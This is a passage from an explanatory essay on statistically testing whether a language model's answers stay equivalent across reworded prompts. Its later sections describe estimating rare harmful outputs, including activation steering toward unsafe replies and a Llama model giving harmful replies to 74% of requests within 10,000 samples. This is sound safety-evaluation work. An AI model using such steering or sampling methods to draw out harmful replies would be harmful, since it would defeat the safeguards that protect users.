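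Sampled tokens are still much more informative than sampled texts, because the tester can sample from the same prefix as often as necessary. This requires an interface that can continue a partial reply.

Price and colleagues show that n/ε² queries are unavoidable even with exact probabilities by constructing two distributions whose differences are hard to find. The opening tokens of a text select one of many blocks. In each block, a coin flip makes the two distributions have nothing in common with unknown probability p and makes them identical otherwise, so the TV is close to p. Where they differ, they differ only at the last token, after a random path of hidden bits. A query reveals about one bit of a path, so learning the result of one coin flip takes about n queries, and estimating p to within ε takes about 1/ε² flips.

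The bound for sampled tokens uses texts made almost entirely of one filler token. At each position, both distributions output the filler token with probability 1 − 1/n. Otherwise, each draws one informative token from its own short list of probabilities and outputs only filler after that. About 63% of texts contain an informative token, so the TV between texts is about 0.63 times the TV between the two lists. Jiao and colleagues proved that estimating the TV between the lists takes at least about K/ε² samples, up to a logarithm. Only one query in n produces such a sample, so the bound is about nK/ε² queries. The best known method uses n times as many, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the number actually needed.

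### Averaging out the noise

With noisy probabilities, Price and colleagues draw each text from one of the two distributions at random and score it by

|P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x))

The average of this score is also TV, and small errors in P and Q can change it only slightly. Each token's probability is read r times and averaged, and the averages are then multiplied together. Doing this for every text takes many readings, because both the number of texts and the number of readings needed per token grow with 1/ε².

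Multilevel Monte Carlo first scores many texts with few readings per token, which gives a biased estimate. Then it takes fewer texts, scores each one with r readings per token and again with 2r, and adds the average difference to correct the estimate. Because both scores come from the same text, most of the random variation cancels. Each further correction doubles the readings per token and halves the number of texts, so every correction takes about the same number of readings, and the total grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

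The method reduced computation modestly in tests on 2,000-token stories from the two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. It cut computation by a factor of up to 1.3 compared with the best fixed number of readings chosen with hindsight. The factor was up to 4.4 compared with a fixed number chosen from the same 64 pilot texts, which is the fairer comparison for a real tester. The method saved no computation when the readings barely varied.

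On an artificial pair of distributions over 128-bit sequences with a known total variation (TV) distance of 0.388, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took roughly 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities. The measured rates imply that halving the error takes about four times as many queries with exact probabilities and nearly nine times as many with sampled tokens, so the gap widens as the target error shrinks.

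The problem looks even worse in real text. In the median 500-token story, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so a tester would have to sample more than 1,000 tokens at that position to see it once or twice. With a simple estimator and 250,000 sampled tokens per story, Price and colleagues recovered only 0.16 of the 0.586 they had measured between the engines.

### When the probabilities are wrong

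A serving program's scoring interface can return the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a finished text in one call, but it runs different code from the code that writes text. On SGLang, it gave zero probability to at least one token in 37% of the stories that SGLang had just written, compared with 0.6% for vLLM. Using the scoring interface changed the estimated TV between the engines from 0.586 to 0.550. Repeating the calls doesn't correct the errors, because the interface returns almost the same wrong numbers each time.

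Price and colleagues replay each text instead. They make the engine generate the text again, recording its probabilities at each step before forcing it to choose the text's next token. With replay, neither engine ever gave zero probability to its own tokens, and the values matched those from the original generation to about 0.00004. Anyone can run the same check on a scoring interface before trusting it. The tester should also score both prompts in a pair the same way. If the tester uses probabilities recorded during generation for one prompt and the scoring interface for the other, the two can appear to differ even when the prompts are identical.

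Random noise inflates the measured distance, as it does when a tester compares answer frequencies. If two prompts have identical distributions and each token's probability has an independent error of 2%, the errors over 500 tokens add up to an apparent TV of roughly 0.2. Averaging 100 readings of every probability reduces it to about 0.025. An error of 2% is realistic, since Price and colleagues measured 1.9% for vLLM when they scored stories in batches of 256, though only 0.03% with the original batches of 512. Repeated readings are not perfectly independent, because each one can affect the server's state for the next, so a tester should check that the estimate has stopped falling.

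If top-k sampling excludes a token after one of the prompts, a text containing it has probability zero there and its score of 1 is correct. But if the sampler uses the whole vocabulary and the interface lists only the top 20 tokens, a missing token is unlikely but still possible. Its probability lies between zero and that of the last listed token, and the tester can calculate the TV at both extremes. The tokens near the cutoff also vary between readings. Over 64 readings of the same prefix with k = 20, the number of different tokens listed exceeded 20 by 3 to 5% for most of the Qwen models and by about 10% for one that routes tokens through different parts of its network.

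### Estimating KL

The simplest estimate of KL divergence samples texts from P and averages ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL never is. A popular correction, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each text's log-ratio. The added term averages zero and makes each text's contribution non-negative.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) recommend the unbiased estimate described earlier, the sum of exact next-token KLs along each sampled text. It applies Rao–Blackwellization at every position, replacing the log-ratio of the sampled token with the average log-ratio over all possible next tokens, given the text so far. They prove that the sum never has a higher variance than the simple estimate. The sum also can't be negative, since each next-token KL is at least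 zero.

They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 texts per prompt. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One text per prompt | Ten texts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
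| Sum of next-token KLs | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Summing the next-token KLs roughly halves the variance, so the check needs about half as many texts. Schulman's correction did badly because the trained model occasionally writes a negative review that was far more likely under the original model, which makes Q(x)/P(x) enormous. Numerical instability in that ratio also biased the average.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) uses the same averaging over tokens to steady the training of a small model on a larger one's reasoning. It calls an exact sum over a vocabulary of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens typically intractable. That seems too pessimistic for a tester who runs the model, because the model already computes a probability for every token, and Amini and colleagues show that the sum doesn't change the order of the total computation. The exact sum is still an obstacle for a tester whose interface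 lists the probabilities of only 20 tokens.

For paired prompts, the sum gives a quick upper bound on TV. In the example with 0.500 and 0.502, the next-token KL is the same at every position, so a single text gives the exact total of 0.004 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.045. With real texts the sum varies, and KL has no maximum, so a sample of a few hundred texts can miss a rare one that would have raised the average a lot. The likelihood-ratio estimator is safer for certifying a tolerance because no single text can score more than 1.

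Noise also affects KL estimates. Price and colleagues note that work on estimating KL generally treats the probabilities a model returns as exact. An independent 2% error in each probability adds about 0.0004 nats per token, or 0.2 nats over 500 tokens. Two identical prompts would then get a Pinsker bound of about 0.32 instead of 0.

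## What does it take to check every pair of prompts in a set?

A specification usually covers many pairs of prompts. "Every pair must be within 0.10" can mean that all pairs on a fixed list meet the tolerance, that most pairs drawn from a stated distribution do, or that every pair in an open-ended set does, including pairs nobody has written yet. A tester can check a fixed list by testing every pair on it and can support a claim about most pairs by testing a few hundred, but no amount of sampling can establish the claim about an open-ended set.

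### All the pairs on a list

Suppose a hospital lists 1,000 pairs of prompts and runs an equivalence test on each, with a tolerance of 0.10 and a 5% chance of passing a bad pair. If the hospital only wants to know whether the whole list passes, it doesn't need to adjust the 5% for the number of pairs. A list with a bad pair passes only if that pair passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

If every pair has to pass, good lists will fail too. If each good pair passes 80% of the time, 1,000 good pairs all pass with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁷. For a list of 1,000 good pairs to pass 80% of the time, each pair can fail at most about 0.02% of the time.

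A hospital that wants to know which pairs are safe also has to guard against wrong passes. If 100 of the pairs are exactly at the tolerance, tests at the 5% level will pass about five of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test is run at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of any wrong pass to at most 5%, even if some pairs share a prompt. The table shows how much sampling this takes for pairs in which both prompts lead to "yes" with probability 0.87.

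| What the hospital wants | Chance of passing a bad pair | Chance of failing a good pair | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one pair | 5% | 20% | 190 |
| One verdict on the whole list | 5% | 0.02% | 650 |
| A verdict on each pair, with no wrong passes | 0.005% | 20% | 610 |
| No wrong passes and no wrong failures | 0.005% | 0.02% | 1,310 |

The strictest version needs about seven times as many answers per prompt as a single pair does, for a total of 2.6 million answers for the list. These would cost about $26 at the price Acharyya and colleagues paid for one-word answers. Longer lists need only slightly more answers per pair, because the chance of a large random error falls exponentially with the number of samples. A million pairs would take about 2,500 answers per prompt.

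Pairs whose gap is close to the tolerance need many more answers. For a pair like the two Fisher prompts, with a gap of 0.078, the strictest version raises the number of answers needed per prompt from 2,100 to about 18,500. It makes sense to test the whole list with a moderate number of answers first, then collect more only for the pairs that remain undecided.

### Most pairs from a stated distribution

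To test a claim about most pairs, the tester first has to specify how to draw them. For example, the tester might pick one of the hospital's 500 standard questions at random and pair it with a paraphrasing program's rewording.

Suppose the tester draws 300 pairs this way and none violates the tolerance. If 1% of all pairs violated it, a sample of 300 would contain no violations with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of pairs violate the tolerance. Ahmadian and Torfah use the same calculation for properties that are either true or false of a sampled run. With a 1% threshold and 95% confidence, their rule stops after 299 samples without a violation.

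That calculation assumes that the tester can see whether a pair violates the tolerance. In practice each pair gets its own statistical check, which might pass a bad pair 5% of the time. If a share s of pairs are violations, at least 0.95s of the checks will fail on average. After 300 passes, the tester can say that 0.95s is below 1%, so s is below about 1.05%. The error of the individual checks hardly matters here, as long as each check uses fresh answers. (If all the pairs share one set of answers to a base prompt, an unlucky set could hide many violations at once.)

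Wrong failures matter more, because if the check fails 20% of good pairs, about 60 of 300 good pairs will fail and the tester can conclude very little. To have an 80% chance that all 300 pass, the test needs a wrong-failure rate below about 0.07% per pair. That takes about 580 answers per prompt for the pairs in the table, or about 350,000 answers in total. The tester can also accept a few failures and report a weaker bound. With three failures among 300 checks, the 95% limit on the share of pairs that violate invariance is about 2.7%.

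A bound of 1% on the share of pairs that violate the tolerance doesn't limit the size of the violations, so a violating pair could have a TV of 1. If the other pairs are within the tolerance of 0.10, the average TV over all pairs is at most about 0.11, but the violating pairs might all be questions about chest pain. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the paraphrasing program writes tidy sentences and patients type "chest hurts??", the 300 passes are weak evidence about the model's behavior on patients' prompts.

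### Every pair in an open-ended set

Testing a sample of pairs cannot establish that every pair meets the tolerance, because the sample may leave out a bad pair. If one pair in a million is bad, a random sample of 300 pairs will contain no bad pair 99.97% of the time, and a sample of three million will contain none 5% of the time. If the set is open-ended, no number of draws can cover all of it. Users who keep rewording a question until the answer changes also aren't drawing from the tester's distribution.

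Ahmadian and Torfah tested a circuit that controls a shared data line, checking the property that the address the circuit is contacting cannot affect the signal on that line. The circuit violates this property by design, and MCHyper, a program that checks circuits exhaustively, reports the violation. Their own statistical tool, SVHyper, took 90,000 samples and reported that the property held. They explain that the violating runs were too rare to show up, and that SVHyper's result only excludes violations with a probability above the tolerance of 0.05.

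To reach every pair, a tester needs an argument as well as samples. A proof about the surrounding software can sometimes supply one, as with a program that always deletes the user's opinion before the model sees the question. Acharyya and colleagues consider another possibility, which is to assume that the model is continuous in its input:

|p − p₀| ≤ c × (distance between the two prompts)

Here p and p₀ are the "yes" probabilities for the two prompts, and the distance could be the number of changed characters. A tester who knew c could bound the change for every nearby prompt at once, but c is unknown. Estimating it from sampled prompts brings back the same problem, since the steepest change may be between two prompts that nobody tried. Character counts are also a poor measure of meaning. Inserting "not" changes only a few characters but often should reverse the answer, and a c large enough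 to allow that would make the bound too loose for harmless edits.

### Deciding a formula from sampled runs

The logics for probabilistic hyperproperties have their own sampling algorithms, known as statistical model checking. For HyperPCTL*, Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In this test, sampling continues only until there is strong enough evidence to tell whether a probability is above or below a limit.

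Suppose a tester runs two prompts with shared seeds and wants to know whether the answers differ more than 5% of the time. The tester chooses an indifference region around the limit, say from 4% to 6%, in which either verdict is acceptable. After each pair of runs, the test updates the ratio of the data's probability at a disagreement rate of 6% to its probability at 4%. A disagreement multiplies the ratio by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and a match multiplies it by 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.98. For error rates of 1%, the test stops when the ratio reaches 99 or 1/99.

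If the answers really differ 1% of the time, this takes about 270 pairs of runs. At 4% it takes about 1,100. At exactly 5% it takes about 2,400, and the two verdicts are about equally likely.

A TV bound involves several probabilities, so Wang and colleagues extend the test to more dimensions. The values that satisfy the formula form a region, and the indifference region is a band around its edge. When the observed frequencies are well inside the region, the algorithm finds the point beyond the band that best explains the data. It then finds the point inside the region that is hardest to distinguish from that one, and compares their likelihoods. The region must be convex (have no dents), which is true for a TV bound. However, the method treats the probabilities as independent, so each needs its own runs. Three answers and two prompts therefore require six sets of runs, although two sets would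 contain the same information.

The proof of the guarantee for several probabilities has two gaps. First, it shows that one log-likelihood ratio has a higher average than another, but this does not imply that the ratio is also more likely to pass the stopping threshold, as the proof requires. Second, the choice of the two points depends on the data, which Wald's error bound doesn't allow. In experiments with target error rates of 1%, the algorithm still gave the right verdict in at least 98 of 100 runs in every setting.

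The sequential test also needed only about 700 samples for a program with 50 threads that leaks a secret, with an indifference half-width of 0.01. Ahmadian and Torfah checked the same kind of program by estimating the two probabilities and subtracting, which took 203,008 samples for an error of 0.01. The sequential test finishes quickly because the real difference is far above the limit, but it gives only a yes or no answer, while the longer method also gives the size of the difference, about 0.15.

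### A Bayesian version, and what its error rate means

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) replaces the two fixed points with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of the unknown probability. Its test computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the formula is true divided by the probability of the data if the formula is false, with both averaged over the prior. For error rates of 1%, the test accepts the formula when the factor reaches 100 and rejects it when the factor falls to 0.01. Otherwise it doubles the number of samples.

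They tested this on robots that wander around a grid and should collide with probability at most one half. With a uniform prior, eight runs without a collision give a Bayes factor of 511, which is enough for the test to accept. Their implementation of the sequential test needed 256 runs on average in one easy case where both methods reached a verdict. In the hardest case, which was close to the limit, the Bayesian test took about 3,800 runs and the sequential test about 3,600.

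In several cases where collisions were impossible, their sequential test did not produce a result within 30 minutes. They attribute this to the indifference region, which, as they define it, always includes a probability of zero. The ordinary one-dimensional test does not have this problem. With an indifference region from 0.49 to 0.51, it would stop after 115 runs without a collision.

The Bayesian error rates are averages over the prior, which matters when the tolerance is small. Suppose the limit is a disagreement rate of 5% and the prior is uniform. The test accepts after 64 pairs of runs if at most one of them disagrees. If the true rate is just above 5%, the test wrongly accepts about 16% of the time, even though its nominal error rate is 1%. Under a uniform prior, a violating pair is as likely to disagree 80% of the time as 6%, and large violations are easy to detect, so the average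 error stays low. A tester who expects most violations to be slight needs a different prior or a test that controls the error at the limit.

Das and Prabhakar also handle probabilities of probabilities. The claim that at least 99% of prompt pairs have answers that differ at most 5% of the time has this form. An inner check tests whether each pair meets the 5% limit, and an outer check tests whether at least 99% of pairs pass. If each inner verdict is wrong with probability at most δ, the observed share of passing pairs is within δ of the true share, so they shrink the acceptable region by δ before accepting the claim.

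For a claim about 99% of pairs, an inner error of 5% would eliminate the region. The calculation for 300 pairs avoids this because a 5% error means missing at most 5% of the violations, which is a tiny share of all pairs. The proof in Das and Prabhakar starts from the same proportional bound but replaces it with a simpler additive one. The additive bound is only slightly looser when the limit is near one half, as in their experiments, but much looser when violations are rare.

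### A maximum over averages

QHL can state the claim about every pair directly, as a maximum over prompts of an average over runs. Ahmadian and Torfah estimate nested formulas like this with a recursive algorithm that runs a complete estimate of the inner part for each sampled value of the outer variable. Errors add up across levels, so the algorithm divides the permitted error equally among the quantifiers. It also divides the permitted chance of failure, using half of each quantifier's share for that quantifier's own sampling and splitting the other half among its inner estimates.

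To estimate an average, the algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to fix the number of samples in advance. The number needed for a maximum isn't known in advance, so the algorithm draws samples in batches and gives batch m a share of 6/(π²m²) of the allowance. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many batches it draws.

Their main example asks how likely an attacker is to guess a user's password with the best single guess, which is a maximum over guesses of an average over users. The total error is 0.02 and the chance of failure 5%. Each level gets an error of 0.01, and each guess in the first batch of 100 gets a failure allowance of 0.000076 for its own average. By Hoeffding's inequality, each average in that batch then takes

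ln(2/0.000076) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 50,900 samples

The smaller allowances in the next two batches raise the number of samples per guess to about 57,800 and 61,900. The three batches of 100 guesses add up to the reported 17,059,000 samples. The estimate was 0.188, and the true value was 0.185.

If each sample were a one-word answer from a small language model, this would cost about $170. But nearly all of the samples are used to compute the averages, and the maximum is based on only 300 guesses. The example is also unusually favourable, because SVHyper presumably drew guesses in proportion to their popularity, so the best guess was the one it was most likely to draw. In a set of prompts, however, the worst pair may well be among the rarest.

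### Does the guarantee for the maximum hold?

Ahmadian and Torfah estimate the maximum with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. They keep the values above a high threshold u, such as the top 5%, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to them. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at

u − σ/ξ

and this endpoint is their estimate of the maximum. They stop sampling when the estimated standard error of the endpoint is small enough.

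The soundness theorem states that the final estimate for any formula is within the permitted error with the stated confidence. The proof adds up the errors and failure probabilities of all the parts, which is valid if each part meets its own error bound at its own confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for any number of samples, but the estimate of the maximum relies on approximations that become exact only as the threshold approaches the true maximum and the number of values above the threshold grows. With 300 guesses and a threshold at the top 5%, the fit uses only 15 values.

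A curve fitted to a sample of distances can greatly underestimate the maximum. Suppose nearly all pairs of prompts have distances spread smoothly between 0 and 0.04, but one pair in 10,000 has a distance between 0.8 and 0.9. A random sample of 300 pairs misses the large distances 97% of the time. The fitted curve then ends near 0.04, while the true maximum is 0.9. The limiting theory still applies to this distribution, but only for samples large enough to contain many of the rare pairs.

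The proof has another gap where it combines the levels, because it treats the maximum as off by at most 0.01 whenever every inner average is. This is true of the largest value in a sample but not of a fitted endpoint. With σ = 0.01, changing ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 moves the endpoint from 0.05 above the threshold to 0.10 above it, and small errors in 15 values can easily change ξ that much. Stopping when the standard error looks small is also a problem, because the normal approximation behind it requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the data.

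The theorem is therefore best read as conditional on a well-behaved tail and a large enough sample. For true-or-false properties, Ahmadian and Torfah drop extreme value theory and redefine the maximum to exclude violations whose probability is below the tolerance. This makes the result a claim about most pairs, which sampling can support.

### Comparing a prompt with its harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues instead ask whether a new prompt changes the answer distribution more than harmless rewordings do, since even dots in someone's initials change it. The user supplies a set of rewordings that ought to be equivalent. Their "yes" probabilities span an unknown range from a to b, and the null hypothesis is that the new prompt's "yes" probability lies in that range.

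The test samples m rewordings from the set, draws r answers to each and r answers to the new prompt, and computes

T = the smallest gap between the new prompt's "yes" frequency and that of any sampled reworded prompt

The test flags the new prompt if T is above a threshold t. Sampling more rewordings covers the range better, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer answers for each. It also makes it more likely that one noisy estimate will land near the new prompt by accident.

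To divide the budget, the tester first runs a small pilot to estimate a and b. The algorithm then searches for the t, m and r that give the best guaranteed average power while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. If the rewordings' probabilities are spread evenly between a and b, and r is large, that rate is at most

(1 − (t − √(ln r / r)) / (b − a))ᵐ + 2m/√r

The first term is the chance that none of the m rewordings falls close to a new prompt at the edge of the range. The second is the chance that an estimate is off by more than √(ln r / r). For both to approach zero, r must grow faster than m², so most of the budget goes into repeated answers to a few rewordings.

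The experiment used about 70 prompts, each asking whether Fisher was a great man, with different combinations of titles, spellings of his name and phrases such as "worked as a biostatistician". The test rarely flagged the version with dots. It readily flagged a version that called Fisher a eugenicist and, when the budget was large enough, one that used "geneticist". The false-alarm bound fell below the chosen 10% only for budgets of at least two million answers, so the 10% limit isn't guaranteed for the smaller budgets, which started at 20,000.

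Even for one of the larger tests, the theorem's bound on the false-alarm rate is above 10%. For a budget of five million, the paper reports m = 26 and r = 192,307, which makes the term 2m/√r alone 0.119. The published algorithm's validity check uses 2m/r where the theorem has 2m/√r, which may explain why this setting passed. The bound is loose, so the real false-alarm rate may still be under 10%. The paper also acknowledges that the measured probabilities were not evenly spread, although the theorem assumes they are.

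Passing this test is not evidence that a prompt is harmless. The null hypothesis is that the new prompt belongs with the others, so a small sample makes a pass more likely, as in an ordinary significance test. In the five-million-answer example, the estimated range was 0.898 to 1 and the threshold was 0.085, so a prompt could lower the "yes" probability to about 0.82 and still pass.

The test also accepts whatever variation the model already shows, which is a drawback of using any paraphrase baseline as a tolerance. Suppose harmless rewordings of a question give "yes" probabilities from 0.30 to 0.90. If a user's stated opinion then moves the probability from 0.35 to 0.85, the new prompt still passes because 0.85 is inside that range.

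Sampling noise in the pilot can widen the range further. With 20 rewordings and 50 answers each, as in the experiment, the lowest and highest "yes" frequencies would differ by about 0.11 on average even if every rewording had a "yes" probability of exactly 0.95. The estimated range in the example was 0.102 wide, so noise could account for much of it.

The test still suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model reacts to the word "eugenicist". A hospital writing a specification could first require that the harmless rewordings all lie within the tolerance of one another, which means checking every pair. It could then require the new prompt to lie within the same tolerance of each rewording. A model whose probability of "yes" ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 across the rewordings would fail the first step, before the prompt with the added opinion was tested.

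## Can sampling rule out a difference that shows up rarely?

A limit on total variation distance (TV) restricts how much probability can move between two answer distributions, but not which answers it moves to. Suppose the triage assistant never recommends a dangerous dose of a drug after one wording of a question, but does so once in 1,000 runs after another. If nothing else changes, the TV is 0.001, so the pair meets even a tolerance of 0.002. Over a million conversations, the second wording would lead to about 1,000 dangerous recommendations, and a tolerance of 0.01 would allow about 10,000.

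The equivalence tests described earlier would usually not reveal the problem. Certifying a typical pair at a tolerance of 0.10 takes 190 answers per prompt, and 83% of the time those answers contain no dangerous recommendation. Even if one appeared, the pair would still pass, correctly, because its TV is far below 0.10.

### How rare differences add up

If m patients ask the question in separate conversations, we can compare the distributions over whole batches of m answers. The earlier bound for the tokens of a text applies to these answers too:

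TV of the batches ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)^m

The dangerous dose reaches this limit exactly. The event that at least one patient receives it has probability 0 for one wording and 1 − 0.999^m for the other. When a common answer changes by the same amount, the batches move apart much more slowly:

| Conversations | Dangerous answer, 0 to 0.001 | Common answer, 0.500 to 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
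| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | over 0.9999 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | almost exactly 1 | 0.68 |

A hospital that cares about average harm can ignore the batches and multiply 0.001 by the number of patients. If a single case would be unacceptable, the hospital needs the middle column.

### Why samples cannot confirm a ratio bound

A bound on the ratio of an answer's probabilities after the two prompts would exclude the dangerous dose, because no finite bound can hold if an answer is possible after one prompt and impossible after the other. But such a bound is hard to check by sampling, because an answer that never appears may have zero probability or a probability too small to show up in that many runs.

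Suppose the ratio limit is 1.5 and the second wording leads to the dangerous answer once in a million runs. If the first wording leads to it 1.5 times in a million, the pair meets the limit. If the first wording leads to it once in a trillion, the ratio is a million, far over the limit. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to see the answer after the first wording, but 100,000 runs of that wording would contain no example 86% of the time at the higher rate and practically always at the lower rate. More runs would settle this pair, but a rarer answer would need even more.

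Gilbert and McMillan (2018) formalize this argument in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*. They prove that no finite number of samples is enough for a test to accept programs within the ratio limit at least two thirds of the time and also reject programs clearly beyond it at least two thirds of the time. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, show that letting the tester decide during sampling when to stop doesn't help. For any precision and confidence the tester chooses, there is some pair of distributions for which the estimate fails to achieve them.

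Samples can still show that a ratio bound is false. If the dangerous answer appears 100 times in 100,000 runs of one prompt and never in 100,000 runs of the other, the tester can be 95% confident that the ratio of the two probabilities is above 20.

Both theorems also assume that the tester can only draw samples. When the answer is a single token, a tester who can see the token probabilities can read a probability of one in a billion as easily as one of a half, and can check the ratio directly. For longer answers, there are again too many possible texts to sum over.

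### Versions that samples can test

Adding a slack δ to the ratio bound makes it testable. Gilbert and McMillan's test takes each answer's frequency after one prompt, subtracts r times its frequency after the other, and adds up the positive results. It accepts if the total is below δ plus a margin α. The test needs on the order of n/α² runs per prompt, where n is the number of possible answers.

This takes many runs if the margin has to be small enough to exclude the dangerous dose. With three answers, a factor of 1.5 and a margin of 0.001, Gilbert and McMillan's guarantee requires 39 million runs per prompt and still allows a one-in-three chance of error. Privacy researchers often want a δ near one in 100 million, and Gilbert and McMillan concede that a margin of that size may be infeasible. Most of the runs are needed because of random variation in the common answers. A few thousand runs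 would usually be enough to notice an answer that appears once in 1,000, so it makes sense to check dangerous answers separately.

A pure ratio bound can also be tested if every answer has probability at least β after both prompts. Gilbert and McMillan's test for this case also uses the program owner's description of the output distributions, which the tester doesn't have to trust. The number of runs needed per prompt lies between roughly 1/(βα²) and (ln n)/(α²β²), where α is now the margin in the logarithm of the ratio. With three answers, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, that is between 100,000 and 110 million runs. An untruncated softmax gives every text a positive probability, but the minimum is far too small to be useful here.

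Rényi and concentrated differential privacy are other relaxations that replace the limit on the maximum ratio with a limit on averages that involve the ratio. They don't solve the problem, because those averages can also be infinite when the TV is tiny.

If the tester can calculate the probability of each output under both distributions, the likelihood-ratio estimator for TV extends to the slack. The tester draws texts from P, scores each one

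max(0, 1 − r·Q(x)/P(x))

and averages the scores. With r = 1 this is the TV estimator. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) turns such samples into an upper confidence limit on the slack, and uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The tester has to repeat the calculation with P and Q exchanged, since the slack can differ between the two directions.

Privacy auditors who have only samples mostly look for violations. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) says that it can be very hard to reliably detect violations of the bound with slack from a reasonable number of samples. It instead tests a distance based on kernels, which measure how similar two outputs are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) tries a related method for pure ratio bounds on six programs known to violate privacy. The method caught violations more often than an existing tester,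 with far fewer samples. Earlier methods had needed millions of samples to catch some violations in one of these programs. As with an ordinary significance test, finding no violation doesn't show that the bound holds.

### Counting runs without an occurrence

A hospital can replace the ratio limit with a ceiling on the probability of each dangerous answer, such as one in 10,000 after every prompt. To support this ceiling with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 runs of each prompt in which the answer never appears, by the same calculation that gave 300 pairs for a limit of 1%. The required number of runs is about three divided by the ceiling, so a ceiling of one in a million takes about three million runs of each prompt.

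Sampling 60,000 one-word answers would cost about 60 cents at Acharyya and colleagues' price. The same number of answers from a model that reasons at length would cost $6,000 at ten cents each. A model that is safely below the ceiling can also fail the test. If its true rate is one in 100,000, 30,000 runs contain at least one dangerous answer 26% of the time. A tester who decides in advance to allow one dangerous answer needs about 47,000 runs.

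The test also depends on recognising dangerous answers. If an automatic judge misses half of them, 30,000 runs without a flag support a ceiling on their rate no lower than one in 5,000. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the tester should expect about three false alarms and will have to read the flagged replies.

If two prompts each produce the dangerous answer with probability below one in 10,000, those probabilities differ by less than one in 10,000. One could still be many times the other, but over a million conversations the rewording would add at most 100 dangerous answers on average.

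### Making the rare answer more common

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities that are too small for plain sampling. The tester samples texts from an altered model that gives the dangerous answer more often, then weights each dangerous text by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a dangerous text has probability 0.0001 under the real model and 0.10 under the altered model, each occurrence counts as 0.001. It would appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, but usually not at all in 500 from the real one.

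In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fixed the temperature at 0 and drew prompts at random, so the randomness came from the prompts instead of from sampling the output. They estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top choice. The true frequencies, measured with about 4.3 billion random prompts, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

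Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for prompts that produce the token. Their main alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations just before the output, splits each one into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling on models with one to four layers. However, they adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true frequencies, which a real tester would not know.

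In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned zero, while activation extrapolation overestimated the probability. They propose multilevel splitting, which keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage, so if one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

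Multilevel splitting was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Across the estimators, the spread of these errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Activation extrapolation did better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Multilevel splitting also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu say their method does not certify safety.

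### Rare answers to one prompt

For paired prompts, we need the probability that the model samples a rare answer to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this by steering the model. They subtract its average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples, and add a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes. To keep the steered model close to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after a number of tokens.

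They tested this on five models and 313 harmful requests. With plain sampling at temperature 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests in 10,000 tries, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. Importance sampling generally matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 samples for probabilities near one in 10,000.

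The method needs the model's weights, and it assumes that the steered model gives every important kind of harmful reply reasonably often. If that model almost never gives the kind that accounts for 90% of the real harm, the estimate will usually be about ten times too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. The comparison also excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through complete texts that favours the rare behaviour, but its experiments measure readability in a model trained on children's stories.

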